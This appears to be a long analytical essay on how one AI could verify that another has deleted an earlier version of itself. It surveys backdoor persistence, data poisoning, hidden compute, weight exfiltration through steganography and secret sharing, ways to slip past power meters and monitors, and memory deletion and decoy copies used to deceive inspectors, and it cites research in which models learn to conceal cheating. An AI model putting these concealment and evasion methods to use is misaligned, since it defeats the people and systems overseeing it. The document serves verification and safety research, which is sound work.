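Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare another approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts but gets 15% of questions wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each answer and somebody wants to know 3 + 4. They pick a random number, such as 58, and ask three other questions:

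3 + 58 = 61

4 − 58 = 46

61 + 46 = 7

An attacker's tampering with the answer to 3 + 4 would make no difference, because the program never receives that question. The probability that all three answers are correct is about 0.85³, or 61%. Repeating this with many random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the correct result.

This works because anyone can reconstruct one sum from others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their method requires no assumptions about the suspect model and uses only its answers, so it works even on undetectable backdoors. But nobody has shown that the right decisions for an AI running factories have any such structure.

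B could also train the successor further to try to damage a backdoor. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments at Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a specialised method that worked better and did not require knowing the trigger, but says the method does not guarantee removal. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the owner of any network can convert it into one of similar size that gives the same answers but cannot be changed by ordinary training. Most natural versions of their signature backdoor also survive further training.

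### Replaying the training

B could check how A made the successor instead of searching the finished version. It would replay parts of the training, as it would to check for old weights hidden in the successor. A would use an agreed program, data and starting weights, save a checkpoint at regular intervals and give B the hash of each one. A secure facility would then repeat the intervals B chose and compare the hash of each result with the one A gave for the end of that interval.

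Random sampling is much weaker here than in a memory test, because A needs to cheat in only one interval, by replacing the honest weights with ones that contain a backdoor. If there are 1,000 intervals and B replays 100, B has a 10% chance of replaying that one. For a 95% chance, B has to replay 950, which takes almost as much computing power as A used.

Replaying the training may be practical if the promised change is small. At the speeds assumed earlier, a thousand GPUs could train a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens in about 18 minutes. But a short replay has to start from an existing model. If that model is A's earlier version, the first checkpoint in the record is the file A promised to delete, and the facility will have to destroy its copy too.

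A could instead give B a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also warn that the proof must cover how the random numbers were chosen. In their backdoored networks with one hidden layer, the company follows the program exactly and cheats only in choosing those numbers, so a replay that reused them would match perfectly.

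They suggest three remedies: B supplies the random numbers, A proves that it chose them fairly, or several independent servers generate them together. A and B could also create the numbers jointly, as they would for the network taps. If training starts from random weights, these numbers must also determine those weights.

### What the agreed data could hide

If B has replayed all the training and A could not influence the random numbers or starting weights, A can plant a backdoor only through the data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits how well A can hide it. Suppose A teaches the network to recognise a trigger using examples labelled "trigger" or "not trigger". With as many labelled examples, B could use the same training procedure to teach another network to recognise it. A therefore cannot use this method to plant a trigger that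 is too hard for B to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof does not cover backdoors that enter through random numbers, direct changes to the weights, or training texts designed around the secret.

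The proof also assumes that B has labelled examples. B would have all of A's training data, but it might not know which examples mattered. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how hard that can be to judge. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

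None of the training data contained a German word, and the added lists came from a model behaving normally. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these lists provided a contrast. Without them, the name and the task always appeared together, so the model had no reason to connect the German with the name.

They found a smaller effect with harmful behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with a prompt that asked it to aim only at passing the grading. With that prompt, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time. The rate rose to 15.7% when they added honest examples that used an ordinary prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the model remained about as well behaved as before training.

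B therefore cannot approve A's data by testing each part separately, because a part that seems to have no effect may create a backdoor when B adds its own clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where each example came from, but have not tested this as a defence. Most of their experiments involved fine-tuning two small language models, so it is not known whether the effect also occurs when training a large model from scratch.

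The number lists could pass on the German habit only because both models had the same original weights. A would create the same conditions if its earlier version wrote training data for a successor that started from that version's weights. Starting the successor from different weights would prevent this kind of transfer, but not every effect of mixing data. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used bird names from a nineteenth-century book as training data, without a teacher model, and adding clean examples still strengthened a backdoor.

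### Starting weights that A supplied

A perfect replay shows only what training did to the starting weights. If A supplied those weights, they could already contain a backdoor that survives the agreed training. B would then face the original problem of searching a finished network.

Starting from random weights that A and B chose together would avoid this, but the successor would lack whatever A's earlier version knew about running factories. Unless the two build the successor together, A will probably want to supply data to teach it those skills, and B will have to trust that data. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) likewise consider verification much harder when the company training a model provides expertise as well as computing power.

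Starting from a public model would still require B to trust its maker and everyone whose writing went into its training data. Clarke and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. An AI that expected to make promises of this kind could have put such documents online years before the deal.

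## How could a copy on undeclared machines be found?

B has a good chance of finding a copy of the earlier version that is running on thousands of chips, because such a site uses a lot of power and needs staff. A copy on an unplugged drive uses no power, so B could find it only through people, records or a lucky physical search. Searching in several ways can make it unlikely that B has missed a running copy, but it can't rule out a stored one.

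### Storing a copy and running one

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single pocket-sized drive. To run the model, A has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips. The weights alone would fill 25 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 13 if A compressed them to one byte per weight. A would need more chips to run many factories at once. The AI in the earlier examples, with 70 billion weights, fits on two H100s.

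*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that each H100 uses about 1 kilowatt in practice, including its share of the server, and that cooling adds about 60%. A site with 16 chips would therefore use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The table applies the same rate to sites of other sizes. The descriptions of the three largest sites come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

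| H100 chips | Power, including cooling | What an observer outside would notice |
|---|---|---|
| none (a stored copy) | none | nothing |
| 2 | 3 kW | nothing unusual |
| 16 | 26 kW | too much power for a house, but normal for many businesses |
| 100 | 160 kW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | large cooling plant, unusual on a building of that size |

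Most research on hidden AI computers is about states that might secretly train a powerful new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. B's problem is harder because A has already trained the earlier version and may need to run only one copy of it.

### Proving a negative

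Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that a state can easily prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but has great difficulty proving it lacks one. They describe three ways inspectors cope with this: asking for a declaration and checking it, looking separately for anything it left out, and tracking inputs that exist only in limited amounts. For example, if B knows how many chips A has and what nearly all of them are doing, few are left to run a hidden copy.

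South Africa's nuclear disarmament shows how useful a limited input can be. The country built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. International inspectors compared its enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium it had declared, to judge whether any weapons material was missing. This works because uranium can't be copied, so the amounts produced, used and remaining have to add up. Weights can't be checked this way, because copying them uses nothing up. B can count the chips that a copy would need to run, but that won't help it find a copy stored on a drive.

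A refusal to cooperate with inspectors can be hard to interpret, as it was in Iraq. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would learn about his security forces and that foreign powers would use that knowledge to attack him. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found remnants of old chemical weapons but no stockpile. If A kept B's inspectors out of a building, it might be hiding the earlier version, or protecting trade secrets or its data centre's defences.

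### Accounting for the declared machines

A hidden copy could run on machines that A has declared, alongside their normal work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called *compute accounting*. The owner records every job its chips do, and the verifier repeats some of the jobs to check the record. The owner then shows that the chips had too little time left over to break the agreement.

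Suppose A has 10,000 chips and B can account for 97% of their time. The other 3% equals 300 chips working full time. That is too few for most large training runs, but enough to run 150 copies of an AI that fits on two chips.

B could also put a meter that A's software cannot alter on A's power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The same calculation can use different amounts of energy, because multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A could do its declared work in the way that uses the least energy, claim to have done it in the way that uses the most, and use the difference to run the earlier version.

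The most hidden work that the meter could miss, as a share of what the chip can do, is the smaller of

(h × (r_high − r_low) + e) / r_hidden and (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation. The lowest energy per hidden operation is r_hidden, and e allows for uncertainty about the chip's background power. The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by the time left on the chip. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, so g is 2. They measured r_hidden at 0.51 picojoules, and e comes to about 0.13. The worst case is when h is 0.42:

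(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16 and 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter could therefore miss more work than the chip can do at its normal 16-bit speed. This is an upper limit that a real cheat might not reach. In tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

The limit falls to 5.9% if B also repeats the declared work on its own chips, knows how fast A's chips were running, and can assume that the hidden work resembles a normal language model. But B does not yet have a practical way to check the chips' speed. Kimpson and colleagues tested one chip at a time using its built-in energy counter, so a meter on a whole building would probably be less precise. Even if the 5.9% limit held for all 10,000 of A's chips, A could still hide the work of 590 chips.

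### Searching for hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. They cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four smaller ones. These results are for data centres whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if their owners tried to hide them.

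An undeclared data centre might be under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that underwater data centres with the power of 100,000 H100s are technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. No single type of sensor would rule them out, but underwater microphones and robot submarines could help find them, and maintenance might reveal a site. Data centres in old mines would be easier to maintain, and their owner could disguise the building work as mining, but they may be easier to detect once finished.

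For smaller sites, Parshall proposes using electricity records. Most businesses use much less power at night, whereas AI chips doing a long job run around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six used power this steadily. Electricity companies already look for hidden users in a similar way. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power going into each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and a gap suggested theft. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 AI chips. The company eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

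A could hide its chips' power use by putting them in a building that already uses a lot of power. Parshall counts about 235,000 sites in the United States that use at least five times as much power as a group of 16 chips. Inspectors could still catch a large secret training project, because it would need many such groups. If it needed 130, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years with fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year.

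If A needed only one group of 16 chips, B would have to inspect 95% of the possible sites, or about 223,000, for the same chance of finding it. The US workplace safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year, and at that rate the search would take more than seven years. During that time, A could move the chips to a building that B had already checked. Two chips would be even harder to find. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and two chips with cooling would use less than that. Parshall's method also leaves out sites that generate their own power, and A could put its chips in a country that did not share its records.

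### Tracking the chips

Because hidden data centres are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Owners would register each chip and its location, and inspectors would count a random sample and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed.

A chip could also use distance bounding to prove roughly where it is, by replying quickly to servers at known locations. But if A extracted the chip's secret key, a different computer could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that secure chips of this kind were at least two years away.

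The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A would need only two of these to run an AI with 70 billion weights.

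A complete register wouldn't solve the problem either, because A could rent registered chips from a cloud company under another name. The register would show who owned the chips but not whose weights they were running. And nobody keeps a register of ordinary drives, which are all that A needs to store a copy.

### People who know about the copy

People can reveal a copy whether it is stored or running. Baker and colleagues recommend protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and using national intelligence agencies. These methods need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating, how loyal those people are, and how well they can lie.

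Someone who knows about the copy might tell B, and this becomes more likely as more people know. If each person has an independent 5% chance of telling, the chance that at least one of ten people does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A secret training project would involve many people. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips needs a technician's visit about once a year, and electricians and internet suppliers might also notice something. But a technician who replaces a broken fan doesn't need to know which weights the machine is running, and an AI that planned the copying itself might not have told anyone.

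The successor could be B's best informant, since it doesn't want the earlier version back. It can tell B everything it remembers about A's machines, suppliers and payments. But the earlier version knew that B would question the successor, so it had a reason to delete those memories before the change.

According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, intelligence agencies' estimates of a rival's hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, have typically been within 15% of the true figure. The post says AI chips will probably be easier to count than missiles, but still assumes that a government could hide 5% of them. With estimates this accurate, B could tell whether A had a large secret data centre, but not whether it had a few extra chips.

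### Copies that left before the checks began

Checks on A's network can stop new copies from leaving, but they have no effect on a copy that has already left. Over an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits a second, A could send out 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes. Someone could also carry a drive out of the building.

The same LessWrong post suggests limiting each rack of servers to sending 100 kilobytes a second. The limit can be this low because AI systems that work with text need very little data. The post estimates that each rack takes in about 20 kilobytes a second, based on a figure of 480 trillion fragments of text a month for all of Google's AI services. Recomputing a sample of the outputs would further reduce the amount of data A could hide. The post says that current prototypes would still let A hide data in about 1% of the traffic, or 1 kilobyte a second.

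| What A sends out | Size | At 100 KB a second | At 1 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights | 2 TB | 231 days | 63 years |
| The same, compressed to four bits per weight | 500 GB | 58 days | 16 years |
| 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 16 days | 4.4 years |
| A small file of differences for 70 billion weights | 0.55 GB | 1.5 hours | 6 days |

These times are for one rack. If A had 1,000 racks and each sent a different part of the file, 2 terabytes would take less than six hours at the higher limit. B would therefore also have to limit the total for the whole data centre.

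A could hide the weights in the successor's normal answers. A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word, and A could encode a secret message in these choices, for example by picking one word for 0 and another for 1. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking data is called *steganography*. If A's service produced a million fragments of text a second and each carried one hidden bit, sending 2 terabytes would take about 185 days.

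*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a monitor that limits this by checking the server's answers against the declared model. Rounding differences still allow some variation in the answers, but the method limits how much data the server could hide in them. If the limit were 1% of what A could otherwise send, the 185 days would become about 50 years. A slower leak also gives the defenders more time to notice and stop it. The paper is about a company whose own server has been hacked, so the company wants the monitor to work. In A's case, B or somebody B trusted would have to run the monitor.

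A monitor that runs for years may also flag an honest A by chance. If B tested the traffic every day with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it could expect three or four false alarms a year. *Anytime-valid* tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a set limit, however often B looks at the results. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies them to this problem.

Harack and colleagues suggest another kind of barrier, in which equipment at the edge of the data centre uses keys from both sides to encrypt everything that leaves. Neither A nor B could then read a stolen file without the other's help. But they warn that no such barrier is perfect, since A might hide data in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp.

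These limits must be in place before the earlier version exists, or at least before A has a reason to save a copy. If B installs them on the day of the deal, it learns only that no copy has left since then. Old records from A's internet provider might show a large transfer, but they wouldn't show what was in it if A had encrypted the file.

### Allies and split copies

A could give the earlier version to an ally instead of hiding it. An ally that had not joined the deal would have no duty to let B's inspectors in. It might also want to restore the earlier version, for instance because A's new goals were worse for it than the old ones. B could insist that A's closest allies join the deal, but B would first have to know who they were.

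A could also split the copy so that no single holder has anything recognisable. Let W be the file of weights. A creates a random file R of the same size, gives R to one ally and gives W ⊕ R to another. Each file on its own is random noise, so B could examine either one without learning anything about the weights. The two allies can recover W by XORing their files.

This arrangement is fragile, because losing either file destroys the copy. A can make it safer with *secret sharing*, for example by creating five files, any three of which are enough to recover the weights. B would have to make sure that at least three of the five were gone. Each extra holder is another party that might reveal the copy, but a storage company holding one of the files wouldn't know what it was.

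A could even encrypt the earlier version, publish the encrypted file on the internet and hide only the key. B would know where the file was, but thousands of people might have downloaded it. A would then have to prove that it had destroyed every copy of a key that could fit on a scrap of paper.

### What B learns from finding nothing

Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A has kept a copy, and that a search would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy exists is

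(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

An estimate of 17% is still too high for the deal in which B stood to gain 10 or lose 90, because that deal required an estimate below 10%. A second search could lower the estimate to about 4%, but only if it was *independent* of the first, meaning it would still have an 80% chance of finding a copy that the first search had missed.

Searching the same places again is less useful, because the copy may be somewhere else. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a copy, if it exists, is somewhere B's search never looks. If the copy is in one of the places B does search, each search finds it eight times out of nine. The first search then has the same 80% chance of success as before, but repeating it does much less:

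| Searches that found nothing | B's estimate if the searches are independent | B's estimate if B repeats the same search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 10 | less than 0.001% | 9.1% |

If B stood to lose 990, it would need an estimate below 1%. Three independent searches would bring the estimate that low, but repeating the same search any number of times would not.

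Searches that seem different may have the same weakness. Satellite images and electricity records both work only if the copy uses a lot of power, so A could defeat both by running the copy on two chips. Interviewing A's former staff would be a more independent check, since it could reveal a copy of any size.

Stored copies weaken the result further. Suppose any copy A has kept is equally likely to be running or on an unplugged drive, and B's search finds a running copy 80% of the time but never finds a drive. After one search that finds nothing, B's estimate of the probability that A kept a copy falls only from 50% to 37.5%. Even if B could rule out a running copy completely, the estimate would still be 33%.

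States have faced the same question of how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks in early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than scientific findings. The two countries could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

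Daley also warns that more inspections can make an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors who look for a hidden copy will learn about A's factories, suppliers and defences, and A may respond by restricting what they can see. B is then less certain and asks for more access, which worries A further. A and B could limit this by agreeing beforehand on what the inspectors may record and how small a chance of a hidden copy B will accept.

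## Can an agreement make a kept copy useless?

An agreement can make a kept copy much less useful by taking away what the earlier version would control if restored. Penalties can also give A a reason not to keep a copy. Neither works if the earlier version could take everything back by force, or if nobody can enforce penalties against A.

Searches and memory tests lower q, the chance that the earlier version comes back. An agreement can lower the amount B loses if it does. If B gains 10 from an honest deal and loses L when the earlier version returns, the deal is worth accepting as long as

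q < 10 / (10 + L)

When L is 90, q has to be below 10%. Cutting L to 15 raises the limit to 40%. Even after ruling out every running copy, B may still put q at 33% because there could be a copy on an unplugged drive. Cutting L could therefore make a deal possible when searching alone could not.

### Building the successor together

Tim Freeman, writing on the SL4 mailing list, proposed a way for an AI to prove what code it runs. A does not show B its existing code. Instead:

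1. A and B agree on the source code of a new AI.
2. They build a machine to run it, and both watch the whole process to confirm that the machine runs the agreed code.
3. A hands over all its resources to the new AI.
4. A shuts down.

In 2009 Wei Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge in the same way. They would build one new AI, hand over their resources to it, and shut down. Dai called this *secure joint construction*. It provided a mechanism for the merger Dai had suggested the year before, though Dai made clear that the necessary technology was an assumption.

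Dai conjectured that AIs can reach exactly the same agreements by merging as by knowing each other's source code. AIs that could read each other's code would probably all adopt one decision procedure, and would then behave like a single machine spread over several places.

If A and B build a new machine together, B can watch it from the first component onwards, whereas in an ordinary inspection B has to trust that A's machines run the program A presents. Both sides still have to trust the chips, and somebody has to guard the finished machine so that nobody changes its memory later.

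### The fallback rule

Once the new AI exists, either party might hold back its resources and hope that the other does not. Dai's solution was to program the new AI in advance for that case:

| Who hands over their resources | What the new AI does |
|---|---|
| A and B | carries out the agreed compromise |
| only A | acts exactly as A would have acted |
| only B | acts exactly as B would have acted |

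If only one party transfers its resources to the new AI, it loses nothing, because the AI uses them as that party would have. Suppose A and B each get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they fight. If one cooperates while the other fights, the fighter gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both transfer, the new AI cooperates on behalf of both and each gets 3. If only A transfers, the new AI fights on A's behalf and each gets 1. B therefore does better by transferring if A transfers, and no worse if A doesn't.

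Readers of Dai's proposal worked out that a merger can secure any outcome that gives each party at least its *security level*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the example, each party's security level is 1, so both can safely agree to any compromise that gives each at least 1.

The fallback rule works only if the new AI notices that a party has held something back. The new AI can count factories, so it would notice if A kept ten of its hundred. But if A hands over all hundred and keeps a drive in a rented locker, the transfer appears complete and the new AI carries out the compromise. B watched the new AI being built, but B can't learn from that what else A owned beforehand.

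One participant in the discussion with Dai argued that each side needs some way to see that the transfer of authority is irrevocable. B would then have to trust A and everyone who owes A any allegiance. For an AI with factories, that could include staff, suppliers, other AIs and programs it left running.

### Can advanced AIs design a process that nobody can fake?

People who have discussed such mergers online disagree about whether advanced AIs could trust them. One participant argued that any source code can be faked and that proving one's values gets harder as both AIs become more capable, so two advanced AIs would always suspect each other and end up at war. The participant had also found that almost every business deal involves some cheating, and that the cheating is new each time. On that view, B should not feel safe merely because it cannot think of a way for A to cheat.

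Another participant replied that war wastes resources, so both AIs would gain from a reliable process. Superintelligent AIs would find one, the participant argued, even if people cannot describe it yet. The two AIs could build the new AI at a site they both monitor and gradually transfer their resources to it. They could also design the steps so that if one side departs from the plan, the other benefits. The sceptic answered that an AI able to prove its good faith would also be able to fake the proof.

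Joint construction answers part of the sceptic's objection, because B no longer relies on code that A presents. The hopeful argument is weaker on kept copies, because it shows that both AIs would want a reliable process, but not that one exists. However intelligent B is, it cannot work out that there is a drive in the locker if nothing it can observe depends on the drive being there.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is hopeful about agreements between superintelligences. Two of them could supervise the construction of a third that both trust, and give it power a little at a time. The essay describes a program called FairBot, which reads another program's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different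 programming languages.

The proof assumes that the code each program reads is the code that will run. A kept copy breaks this assumption, because B may read the successor's code correctly and then deal with the earlier version. Advanced AIs might do better to look for an arrangement under which a kept copy hardly matters.

### Would the successor reveal a hidden copy?

A successor that was actually modified as agreed does not want the earlier version back, so it should tell B about any copy it knows of. No published work seems to develop this argument fully, so readers have to judge it by its reasoning.

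The earlier version could get around this by deleting those memories before the change, or by having a person or a separate program make the copy without telling it. Whoever runs an AI's machines may also control its memory. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have a lot of control over what AIs remember and what information reaches them, which makes it hard for an AI to know whom to believe.

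The successor's silence can still tell B something. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A has a copy, and that a successor would know of it and report it 80% of the time. If the successor reports nothing, B's estimate falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

That is low enough for the deal in which B could lose 90. But the 80% figure is plausible only for copies nobody tried to hide, such as old backups A's engineers forgot about. If A planned to cheat, it would have edited the successor's memory, and B's estimate would stay close to 30%.

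Even a successor that knows about a copy may keep quiet if telling B brings a large penalty. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the copy will be used, and that the successor would then lose 100, for an expected loss of 30. If the agreement imposes a penalty of 90 whenever a copy comes to light, the successor does better to say nothing and try to destroy the copy itself.

B can remove this problem by exempting copies that the successor reports. Research on training AI models supports rewarding such reports. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an AI that faces some tasks it can solve and some it cannot. The AI can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. Once the trainers penalize cheating, the AI learns to work honestly on the solvable tasks but to conceal its cheating on the others. It learns to report the impossible tasks instead only if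 the reward for honest reports is high enough. The model concerns training rather than bargaining, and the researchers checked it with only one learning algorithm.

An exemption also lets A use a decoy. The earlier version could leave one copy for the successor to find and hand in, so that B becomes less suspicious while a second copy stays hidden. B should therefore treat a reported copy as one less danger, not as evidence that there are no others.

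The people and AIs who maintain A's machines may be harder to deceive than the successor, because somebody has to connect the drive and load the old weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, which could help with verification if AIs do much of the intellectual work. If the AIs running A's data centre had a similar rule about private agreements, they might refuse to restart the earlier version. But B would also have to check those AIs for hidden overrides, and a simple timer program could restart the old version without their help.

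### Taking away what the copy would control

A copy on a drive does no harm until it controls something. A controls many of its assets only because other computers or people accept its orders. Banks act on instructions from an account holder, and factory machinery follows commands signed with the right key. If A and B change what those systems accept, the earlier version could have no authority over them when it is restored.

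Replacing A's passwords and keys, which the earlier version knows, is the simplest measure. Every bank, supplier and machine has to stop accepting the old keys, and the successor has to create the new ones after the change. This protects the factories from a copy running on another computer. It doesn't help in the original example, where a timer program loads the earlier version onto A's own machines, because the earlier version would find the new keys there.

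To cover that case, the factories could accept major orders only if both the successor and an outside party had signed them. If the earlier version took over the successor's machines and key, it would still need the other signature. If B were the outside party, it could block major orders to A's factories whenever it wanted better terms, so A would probably insist on somebody neutral. The rule works only as long as the earlier version cannot replace the factories' control computers.

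Changing the keys doesn't erase what the earlier version knows. That version would still have the factory designs and anything it had learned about B's plans and weaknesses, and could use these to build new assets. How much L falls therefore depends on whether A's power comes mostly from what it owns or from what it can do.

### Limiting the loss by time and amount

B can also limit L by watching the factories. This is much easier than searching for a copy, because an earlier version that takes over has to start making more paperclips than the deal allows. If it can divert 3 units of value a day, and B notices and cuts off its supplies after five days, B loses 15 units instead of 90. B must keep a way to stop the factories and continue watching them for as long as a copy might survive.

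Handing over the factories in stages limits B's loss only if the earlier version comes back before the transfers are finished. Suppose B transfers them in ten equal batches, each worth 9. If the earlier version comes back after the second batch, B loses only 18. But A can set the timer for the day after the last batch. The successor would keep every promise until then, since it knows nothing of the plan, and B would lose the full 90.

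Stages do give B more time to look for a copy. If B has an independent 10% chance of finding it during each stage, its chance of finding it before the last transfer is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. B gains more by limiting how much is at risk at once. For example, it could lend A one batch of factories and take them back before lending the next. It could then lose at most 9, and by the same formula as before, it could accept a q of up to 53%.

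In game theory, cooperation is fragile when both sides know which round is the last, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Game theorists usually address this in their models by making the number of rounds random. If each round is worth 1 to A and betrayal would bring it 5 immediately, A keeps cooperating only while it expects more than five further rounds. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* concludes from such models that parties that deal with each other early can steer towards a future in which many small exchanges, rather than a few large ones, decide the important outcomes.

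### Covert adversaries

A penalty can discourage A from keeping a copy. The theory comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) studies people who distrust each other but want to calculate something together from private data. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that a dishonest party follows the rules and only tries to learn more than it should, or that it will break any rule. The first assumption is often unrealistic, and protecting against the second kind of party is inefficient.

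Aumann and Lindell proposed an assumption in between, the covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. A protocol against such a party only has to catch cheating with some fixed probability, called the *deterrence factor*, so it can be much faster. Cankaya later applied this assumption to agreements between states on AI.

The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. Let G be what A gains if it cheats and B does not notice, P the chance that B notices, and Λ what A loses in that case. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for others, cheating has a negative expected value when

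(1 − P) × G − P × Λ < 0

which means that Λ has to be more than G × (1 − P) / P. If A would gain 10 and B has a 10% chance of detecting the copy, the penalty has to exceed 90. This assumes that A gains nothing when B catches it. If A could keep the 10 anyway, the penalty would have to exceed 100, as in the simpler rule that detection times cost must be greater than the gain.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if A would gain 10 | Average cost to an honest A with a 2% chance of a false accusation |
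|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 90 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 190 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 990 | 19.8 |

If B has a 2% chance of wrongly accusing an honest A, as assumed in the last column, an honest A expects to lose 2% of the penalty. With a penalty of 990, that is an average loss of 19.8, so A would refuse a deal from which it would otherwise gain only 10.

More thorough checking allows a smaller penalty. In *ReplayAudit*'s example, an auditor checks 10 of 200 records. If the company has tampered with just one record, the penalty has to be more than 19 times its gain. If it has tampered with ten, 1.45 times is enough. Keeping a copy resembles the first case, since A needs only one copy. The experiments in *ReplayAudit* produced evidence of cheating but did not measure whether penalties deterred anyone.

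In a cryptographic protocol, the deterrence factor is a proven minimum. B has no such guarantee for a hidden drive and must estimate P for the best hiding place A could find. Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. Cankaya adds that a cheat can rehearse on a replica of the verification system, then use only the methods that worked reliably.

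Too small a penalty may just make A hide its copy better. In the example model of *Fixed or just hidden?*, the monitor catches open cheating 90% of the time and concealed cheating 10% of the time. If A faced those odds and stood to gain 10, a penalty of 2 would deter it from keeping a copy carelessly, but only a penalty above 90 would deter it from keeping a well-hidden one.

### What deterrence leaves to chance

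A large enough penalty can deter A even when cheating would usually succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to restrain their AI development. In its example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to carry out a secret advance. It gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating and 1.0 if it is caught cheating. Inspections averaging 0.032 findings a month are enough to remove its incentive to cheat, even though a secret advance would still succeed about 68% of the time.

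A low incentive to cheat therefore doesn't mean a low chance that cheating works. If B has underestimated A's gain, A may cheat and will probably get away with it. In that model, the inspectors would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many, to reduce the chance of success from 68% to 10%. *Agreements Have a Clock* also sets an upper limit on checking: neither country will join if the burden of verification exceeds its gain from cooperating.

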